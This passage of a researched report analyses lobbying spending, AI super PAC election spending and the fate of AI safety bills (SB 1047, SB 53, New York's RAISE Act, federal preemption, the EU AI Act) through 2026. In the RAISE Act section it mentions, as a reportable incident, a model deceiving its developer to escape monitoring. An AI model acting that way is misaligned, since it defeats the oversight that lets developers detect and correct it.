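| Microsoft | $9.36 million | Reported total; OpenSecrets gives $10.1 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | Reported total |
| Anthropic | About $3.4 million | Estimate from quarterly and half-year figures |
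| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | $1.8 million | Reported total |
| ARI | $1.1 million to $2.1 million | Estimate |
| OpenAI | A little over $1.1 million | First half only, estimated from its growth |
| CAIP | $152,000 | First half only |

Even on the higher estimate for ARI, Meta spent more than 12 times as much, and the five largest companies in the table together spent 34 times as much. Anthropic spent about 1.6 times as much as ARI, but that gap is recent. In the first quarter of 2024, Anthropic spent $180,000, slightly less than ARI spent in the third quarter of that year. Anthropic's quarterly spending has since grown about elevenfold.

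Lobbying disclosures help test Olson's prediction that the firms with the most at stake should organise before the public does. Industry did begin lobbying on AI first. Public Citizen counted 304 clients lobbying on AI in 2022, before any of the specialised safety groups had registered. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the American Security Fund both entered the Senate's records in September 2023. But many of the early clients cared about self-driving cars or military contracts, and the developers of the most advanced models were still small lobbyists in early 2024. The safety groups, funded by patrons, began lobbying on how to regulate those models at about the same time as the companies.

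The safety groups also hire former government officials as lobbyists, as industry does. Two early ARI lobbyists named in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* were a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former senior official in the White House budget office. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, also runs a lobbying organisation, the Alliance for Secure AI Action. One of its three lobbyists had been a senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026, however, ARI retained a firm whose two lobbyists had never lobbied the federal government before. Legis1 interpreted this as a sign that ARI valued technical knowledge over connections.

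### Why a company's total covers more than AI

Each quarterly form gives a single total covering all issues, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Meta's $26.29 million went to AI lobbying. In the second quarter of 2025, the company also lobbied on misinformation, radio spectrum, liability for users' posts, digital trade and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Amazon's issues included satellites, music licensing, taxes and telehealth.

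If Meta had divided its money equally among the six issues named here, it would have spent about $4.4 million on AI, roughly twice ARI's upper estimate instead of 12 times. There is no reason to think the split was equal, and AI may have taken much more or much less. Because the plausible range is so wide, the headline spending ratio between a large technology company and an AI safety group is a poor measure of their relative effort on AI laws.

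Industry totals can mislead even more. OpenSecrets found that companies in health, finance, insurance and real estate that lobbied on AI spent $503 million on lobbying in 2025, but that figure includes all their work on Medicare payments and banking rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* (2025) gave a narrower estimate, that outside lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, or about $120 million at an annual rate. All federal lobbying came to $5.3 billion, according to BriefGlance's *K Street's $5.3B Boom* (2026), so the firms' AI work would be a little over 2% of the total. That share is far below 26%, though including in-house lobbying would raise it, perhaps by a lot. Most lobbyists who work on AI probably spend much of their time on other issues.

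Lobbying totals are easier to interpret for companies that make little besides AI, though they don't only concern safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, defence procurement and cybersecurity, and Anthropic also reported lobbying on export controls and AI safety standards. Some of this lobbying is an attempt to sell to the government. ARI's total is mixed too, since it includes work on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent.

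Anthropic and Steinhauser's own organisation have both lobbied on safety standards, so Steinhauser overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The disclosure forms don't require lobbyists to state what they asked for, so they can't provide a fair total for each side.

### What the filings leave out

Reports define "lobbying" differently. Filers choose among three standard accounting methods, as the Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) shows. Method A uses the disclosure act's definition and the other two use tax law's, so two organisations could do identical work and report different sums. ARI used Method A in 2024. According to ProPublica, some filers also include state lobbying or other legal work that doesn't belong in a federal report.

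Word searches miss lobbying that filers describe in other terms. A utility that reports lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may have spent the quarter lobbying on data centres. Some of the most important decisions about data centres also happen outside Congress. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, uses the consulting firm of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator. The firm represents the coalition in talks over the rules of PJM, which runs the electricity market in all or part of 13 states. Public Citizen notes that this work doesn't appear in lobbying data.

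The filings also leave out most of the advertising, open letters, research and congressional fellowships that AI safety groups pay for. The Future of Life Institute's multi-state advertising campaign could cost more than ARI has spent on lobbying since it was founded. Companies also advertise and fund research, so counting this spending might not narrow the gap.

Germany asks lobby groups to disclose more than the United States does. The German parliament's lobby register includes the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, with an auditor's report and a breakdown of spending by function. The statements cover the organisation's whole budget, not only the part that meets a legal definition of lobbying.

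Lobbying disclosures don't show whether the lobbying worked. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* argues that the biggest spenders "have been rewarded", citing federal support for data centres and the reversal of a ban on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia's lobbying budget grew sevenfold at about the time of that reversal. But a company has the most reason to lobby when the government is deciding something that affects it, so Nvidia's spending would have risen even if its lobbyists had achieved nothing. Congress also rejected federal preemption of state AI laws twice in 2025, although Meta alone spent far more on lobbying than all the AI safety groups combined.

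## What election spending records show

Super PACs must report, usually within a day or two, which candidates they spend money to support or oppose and how much they spend. Election records therefore show what each AI group wanted more clearly than lobbying reports do, but they cover only part of the money the groups raised.

### The cryptocurrency model

The AI groups copied their methods from the cryptocurrency industry. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million across 67 House and Senate seats in 2024. The leading network, Fairshake, has a lead committee, one super PAC for each party, and a 501(c)(4). Its ads typically don't mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed. Few voters were likely to choose a senator based on cryptocurrency, so the ads presumably used whatever would move votes in that state.

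The industry used the money to reward allies in both parties and to punish critics. In 2024 it spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate seats. It spent $40.1 million in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator it saw as hostile, lost his seat. Fairshake took credit, and Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

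Fairshake claimed to have won 91% of its 2024 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes such figures to a "back the winners" strategy of giving fairly small sums to many candidates who would win anyway. In 2026, Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Ohio also provides a rough test of how much the large sums affected results. When Brown ran again in 2026, the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him, 60% more than in 2024, but he won. 2024 was a good year for Republicans, while 2026 was a very good one for Democrats. His opponents also differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Fairshake claimed too much credit in 2024.

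### The AI networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in funding, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). It copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. These donations make up almost all of the $75.8 million that the network's super PACs had reported raising by July 2026. The industry side therefore depended on a few rich donors as much as any safety group did.

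Those donors became less enthusiastic. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving to it (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Most of its money seems to have come from donors other than Anthropic, although people often describe it as Anthropic's network. When its 501(c)(4) announced in June that it had raised more than $80 million, only $20 million had come from Anthropic, according to Axios. Anthropic then gave another $20 million, which brought its share of the total to at most 40%, if the group's own figure is right.

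Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly attack candidates who side with the AI industry. Guardrails had less than $400,000 in cash in mid-2026, before its autumn fundraising. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. The group announced $4 million of spending in October.

| Network | Main known donors | Organisations | Aim |
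|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Super PACs for Democrats (Think Big), Republicans (American Mission) and data centres (Building the Future); a 501(c)(4), Build American AI | One federal AI law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, other Anthropic staff | Three super PACs and a 501(c)(4) | Binding rules for AI developers, with support from both parties |
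| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and two unions of teachers and professors | A super PAC and a 501(c)(4) | Stronger rules, and making AI industry money a liability |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | A political committee | Making Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry |

Among the smaller groups, You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, sided with Public First. Alliance for a Better Future backed Republicans who favoured the industry.

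Leading the Future's advertising also resembled Fairshake's. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". American Mission spent about $372,000 showing the Gober ad, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The same few donors were paying for both messages. Alliance for a Better Future ran a more direct ad in Kansas, which promoted AI and warned that left-wing Democrats would regulate it for their own benefit.

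### Money raised and money spent

News reports give very different totals because they count different things. The networks' own announcements give the largest totals because they include the nonprofits. Super PAC receipts cover only what those committees took in. Independent expenditures are narrower still, covering only payments for advertising and other campaigning for or against a named candidate.

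| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the whole network, by its own account | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |
| Raised by its super PACs (July 2026) | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Independent expenditures (July 2026) | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |

The $140 million comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the July figures from Citation Needed.

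Public First's super PACs seem to have spent more than twice what they raised, probably because committees report large expenditures almost immediately but income only monthly or quarterly. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the next batch of filings showed a transfer of nearly $10 million from Public First Action to one of the super PACs, which closes most of the gap.

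Citation Needed listed $51.2 million as still available to the Leading the Future network in July, a figure calculated by subtracting independent expenditures from receipts. But the network's lead super PAC held only a little over $31 million at the end of June, Curi reported. Its sister committees may have held some of the $20 million difference, and the rest could have gone on staff, polling or the network's nonprofit. The reported spending is also hard to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on election money, has complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

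Gage gives $72.3 million in independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs for the whole election cycle up to 6 November, while White gives $79 million up to 3 November. Both use federal filings but count different committees. Gage's figure comes from a tracker that follows "a curated set" of committees, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. The tracker probably misses some industry money. It shows $3.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, while press reports give $4.8 million. Hashim and Irwin also report that Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, slightly more than the $27.9 million the tracker showed for the entire industry side three weeks later.

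Curi's figure of $48 million for the safety side is three weeks older than Gage's $44.4 million but higher, because it includes donations by individuals. All these totals predate the post-election reports that committees had to file by 3 December. They also leave out state races, where Meta has put its money, and most of what the nonprofits spend. The Brennan Center found that nonprofits and shell companies with undisclosed donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024.

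### Counting Anthropic as industry

By Gage's count, supporters of regulation outspent the industry. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) instead groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, on the grounds that they all expect to profit from AI and want to influence how governments regulate it. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from this group to super PACs and nonprofits.

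Counting Public First on the industry side would make that side the larger spender. Public First's super PACs had spent $20.8 million by July, so the industry's total would rise from $27.9 million to at least $48.7 million, about two thirds of all the spending. The remaining groups would have spent at most $23.6 million.

The Center's classification is better for judging whether AI companies and their investors dominate the debate, but worse for predicting what a candidate will hear, because Public First and Leading the Future want nearly opposite laws. It also overstates Anthropic's direct role, since the company barred the use of its money in federal elections. That restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's staff and issue advertising, the nonprofit can send more of its other donors' money to super PACs.

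### The fight over Alex Bores

The largest contest over AI in the election cycle was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written a New York AI safety law, and Public First supported him.

Leading the Future and Public First spent $21.3 million on Bores's race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million of that, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. Rogelberg counts $19 million for Bores from all the pro-safety super PACs. Adding Leading the Future's spending brings the total to $27 million, about a third of what AI super PACs spent on federal races that cycle.

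Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who won 39% of the vote. Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but Lasher was already the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

Leading the Future won this race by Citation Needed's measure, which treats a super PAC's goal as achieved if the candidate it opposed loses. But Lasher, who won the congressional nomination, had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation". The industry spent over $8 million, but Lasher wanted much the same laws as the candidate it had attacked.

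Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The attacks may have helped, but $19 million of advertising supporting him could also explain the rise, and little-known candidates often gain support as a campaign goes on.

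There is better evidence that the industry's threats led people to donate to its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving because of Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had so much influence over candidates.

### The November results

After New York, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

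The table shows the notable November results, mostly as Gage lists them.

| Network | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25th), plus safe seats | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None of those listed | Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas |
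| Public First's Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | None of those listed |
| Public First's Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th) |
| Guardrails Alliance, which opposed candidates | All five targets lost | |
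| Tomorrow Together, which opposed candidates | All six targets lost | |

Some of these entries make a network's record look worse than it should. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout in her primary, which she won, so *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the race under mixed results. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election. Public First also spent its money for Marques and Ricketts in primaries, so that spending cannot explain the defeat or the victory in November.

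### Whether safety money won the election

Gage reports that candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together went "11 for 11" in losing. That count includes Jon Husted, Brown's opponent in Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him, so ten candidates lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

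If each of the ten had an 85% chance of losing without any AI money against them, and the races were unrelated, all ten would lose about one time in five. The actual chance would be higher because a national swing moves many races in the same direction.

Public First backed candidates from both parties on the same issue. All four Democrats in the table won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If Public First's support had been decisive, its Republicans should have done better. Party seems to have mattered more, though nine races are too few to prove much.

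A swing to the Democrats doesn't readily explain why Jimmy Gomez, the only Democrat among the ten targets, lost his Los Angeles seat. Guardrails may have caused his defeat, but so may any number of local factors.

The groups' choice of races also inflates their win records. When CNBC counted during the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won every race except the one over Bores. Some of these races were never competitive. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that Gober and another Texas candidate backed by Leading the Future both won without a run-off, after American Mission had spent more than $1.2 million on the pair.

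Voters may also have turned against the AI industry without any influence from super PACs. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll doesn't show how many people changed their vote because of these issues, but it gives another reason candidates friendly to the industry could have lost.

A fairer test would match each targeted candidate with an untargeted one from the same party, in a seat with the same forecast and a similar result last time. If the targeted candidates did worse, the spending might be the reason. But the groups might have used private polls to pick weaker candidates, so the best test would choose targets at random, for example by drawing ten from a list of twenty suitable candidates. Donors might not accept that with control of Congress at stake. It would be easier to show the advertisements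 in randomly chosen parts of each district and compare the votes by precinct.

Even that would miss the purpose Adam Kovacevich, the founder of a technology trade group, sees in much of this spending. He told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians" about what happens to those who regulate AI, or who don't. Any such effect would show up in the bills legislators sponsor and the votes they cast, including legislators no super PAC had mentioned. Leading the Future's signal had become confusing by October, when it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

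## What the fights over AI bills show

If campaign money makes legislators more cautious about AI, the effect should appear in the bills they write. Legislatures publish successive drafts, so anyone can see which demands disappeared, but it is much harder to find out who removed them.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The original bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that each one "lacks hazardous capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law. What to know about SB53*. Its sponsors, the California term for outside groups that propose and promote a bill, were the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against economic inequality.

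The bill was still strict in June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it in *SB 1047* (2024). It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train, and the committee knew of none that large. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and from 2028 the developer would need a certificate from an outside auditor. In serious cases, a court could order the developer to delete the model.

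The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Anthropic objected to the state enforcing rules before any harm had happened. It wanted developers to have more freedom over their precautions and to be liable if those failed (Shaw, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*). Wiener made several of the changes Anthropic wanted in August, and the company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

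In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This was probably not his main reason, because a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models. In the message he also called for rules based on more evidence, and he did commission an expert report afterwards.

Industry lobbying is the obvious alternative explanation for the veto, but a governor of California has good reasons to keep AI companies happy even if they never hire a lobbyist. The three sponsors' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) mentions that 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies were based in the state.

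### California's SB 53

The expert report, published in June 2025, discussed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53, his existing smaller AI bill, to follow the report (Encode AI, 2025). Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund.

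SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and let employees raise concerns anonymously. Because the law sets no standard for the plan's quality, a company that follows a weak plan faces less legal risk than one that publishes a strong plan and departs from it.

The bill became much weaker before it passed. By early September Wiener had removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. Developers now had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if it led to death or injury.

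*SB 53* (2025), written by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that these and other changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". This is unusually direct evidence of influence, although it doesn't show which opponent asked for which change. The San Francisco Public Press requested Wiener's correspondence with the industry, but Wiener didn't respond and legislative officials declined to release the records. The expert report can't explain the cuts, because it had emphasised independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a company's size.

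The official list of the bill's supporters has 56 entries, though three of them are Encode under different names. It includes unions, child-safety groups, the Future of Life Institute and the University of California. Only nine organisations opposed the bill or wanted it amended, but they got much of what they asked for. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

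Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, and would stop competitors from gaining by cutting back on safety. That is a commercial interest of the kind Yandle's theory describes, but a fairly weak one, because SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most duties and so does little to keep out newcomers.

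Some of the opposing trade associations wanted California to cover smaller developers too. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with far fewer resources than its American rivals. They may have been sincere, but extending a bill to more companies also tends to increase opposition to it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI was in a legal battle with Elon Musk over its nonprofit mission, and a party to a lawsuit can subpoena documents from outsiders. The subpoena asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

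Calvin said that OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode told OpenAI that it had no funding from Musk and would not hand over any documents, and it heard nothing more. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a similar demand. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

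Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. Kwon also said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

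OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. Encode had joined the case voluntarily, and one of its funders is the Future of Life Institute, which Musk helped to fund in its early years. But OpenAI could have settled that with a question about money. It is much harder to see why it needed Calvin's messages about a California bill to defend itself against Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

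OpenAI also sought a substantive change to the bill, proposing in a letter to Newsom's office that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other big developers from the main requirements. The final law contains a much narrower version, which lets the state accept incident reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict.

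The subpoenas had no visible effect on SB 53, which passed the following month. They may have deterred other small groups from opposing OpenAI, but a group that stayed quiet would leave no record of it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses in June 2025. Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, who wrote the bill, had left out some of the provisions that caused SB 1047 the most trouble. It didn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, for instance, but it did prohibit them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

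New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it, which gave lobbyists another six months to influence the RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state. The group signed contracts worth over $250,000 with lobbying firms. Its Google advertisements against the Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times.

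Supporters of the bill wrote 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about it, and 84% of New Yorkers supported it in polling. More than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged, according to a Verge report quoted by The Tech Oversight Project (2025). Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser with AI experts and engineers that brought in nearly $250,000. Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco.

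In December Hochul sent the bill back with nearly all its text crossed out and replaced with text from SB 53, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. Legislators then negotiated some of their own provisions back in. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the condition that the legislature replace it, and in March 2026 she signed the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

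| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, signed | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers with the main duties** | Model cost over $100 million to train | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training | Revenue over $500 million |
| **Ban on releasing dangerous models** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Outside audits** | From 2028 | No | No | No |
| **Normal deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
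| **Maximum fine** | 10% of development cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Main office receiving reports** | A new division for frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | A new office that can write rules |

All four texts apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

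*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, lists yearly audits and special whistleblower protections among the provisions that Governor Hochul's changes removed. But neither is in the version the legislature passed, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) sets out in full. Cooley seems to have used an earlier draft. If so, legislators dropped both provisions before the bill reached Hochul, and she weakened it somewhat less than the comparison implies.

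The 72-hour deadline is also a smaller victory than it looks. The original Act required developers to report warning signs, such as the theft of a model's weights, that showed an increased risk of disaster. The amended Act took its definition of an incident from California, so a theft counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The definition requires no injury for one kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York requires developers to report faster than California does, but it covers far fewer kinds of incident than Bores and Gounardes wanted.

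Gounardes blamed pressure from venture capitalists. In her approval message, Hochul instead objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). A third possible explanation is California's SB 53. By December, Hochul had a complete law from another large Democratic state, and the industry was already preparing to obey it. If she wanted to sign a bill without a fight, she might have copied that law even without any advertising. In that case, the concessions the industry won in California would have helped it more in New York than its spending there did.

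Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had urged Hochul to veto the bill but welcomed the final law as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC (2025)). Leading the Future also supported the law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), though it spent heavily against Bores when he ran for Congress.

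### Federal preemption

The industry had less success in Congress. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states from using their own laws to prevent discrimination by AI or to protect children from manipulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Massoglia (2025) notes in *Money in Politics Roundup* that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing it.

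The moratorium had powerful opponents besides the AI safety groups that campaigned against it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors signed letters against it, and child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also opposed it. Any of these might have been enough to defeat it, so no AI safety group can reasonably claim the result as its own. Republican senators in particular had reason to listen to governors of their own party, who objected to losing power whatever they thought about AI.

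The margin also overstates how much senators disliked preemption, because a provision's supporters gain nothing by voting for it once it is certain to lose. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, was among the 99, and Legis1 lists him as still pushing for preemption in 2026.

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, this time with the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It relies on Justice Department lawsuits and on withholding federal broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can pressure states but can't cancel their laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

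Both sides accept preemption in some form. AI safety groups sponsored SB 53, which stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Brad Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach". The safety groups object to losing state laws and getting little or nothing in return, which was also the complaint when Congress overrode state labeling laws for genetically modified food.

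### Congress in 2026

Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC in July 2026 that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". But Transformer reported in December that none of the three main bills to regulate frontier AI would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, revises an earlier draft that included preemption.
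- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

None of them has become law.

ARI ran advertisements against Trahan over the earlier draft of her bill, and the revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone. The advertisements may have influenced the change, but Trahan also needed support from other Democrats. Representative Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, described "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

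Anthropic was circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates attacked it as weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. This is one of the clearer cases of advocates changing a company's position, although so far only on a bill that nobody has introduced. It also shows that Anthropic's money hasn't stopped the wider movement from criticizing the company.

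### The EU AI Act

In 2024, the European Union adopted binding rules for general-purpose AI models before any American state did, and the Future of Life Institute had pressed for them. In November 2023, when negotiations were almost finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the rules with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against strict regulation with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

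The final Act kept binding duties, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, poses a "systemic risk". Advocates don't deserve all the credit, because the European Parliament had already voted for rules on such models in June, and after ChatGPT's release, a law that didn't cover them looked out of date.

Industry had more success after the law passed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a simplification package that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Dozens of European companies had asked for a pause. However, the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, which would have been a good reason for delay even without the lobbying.

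### Public money for AI safety

Advocates wanted governments to test advanced models themselves, and Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023. It is hard to credit the lobbying groups with the first budgets, because Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute in April 2023, before CAIP, the CAIS Action Fund or ARI existed. FLI's open letter, published that March, may have helped, but so may GPT-4, which was released the same month.

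Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in March 2024, the month before ARI's recorded lobbying began. The CAIS Action Fund had registered in 2023, so it could have played some part in that first budget. ARI has since lobbied on federal spending for AI, but its filings don't show whether this produced any money.

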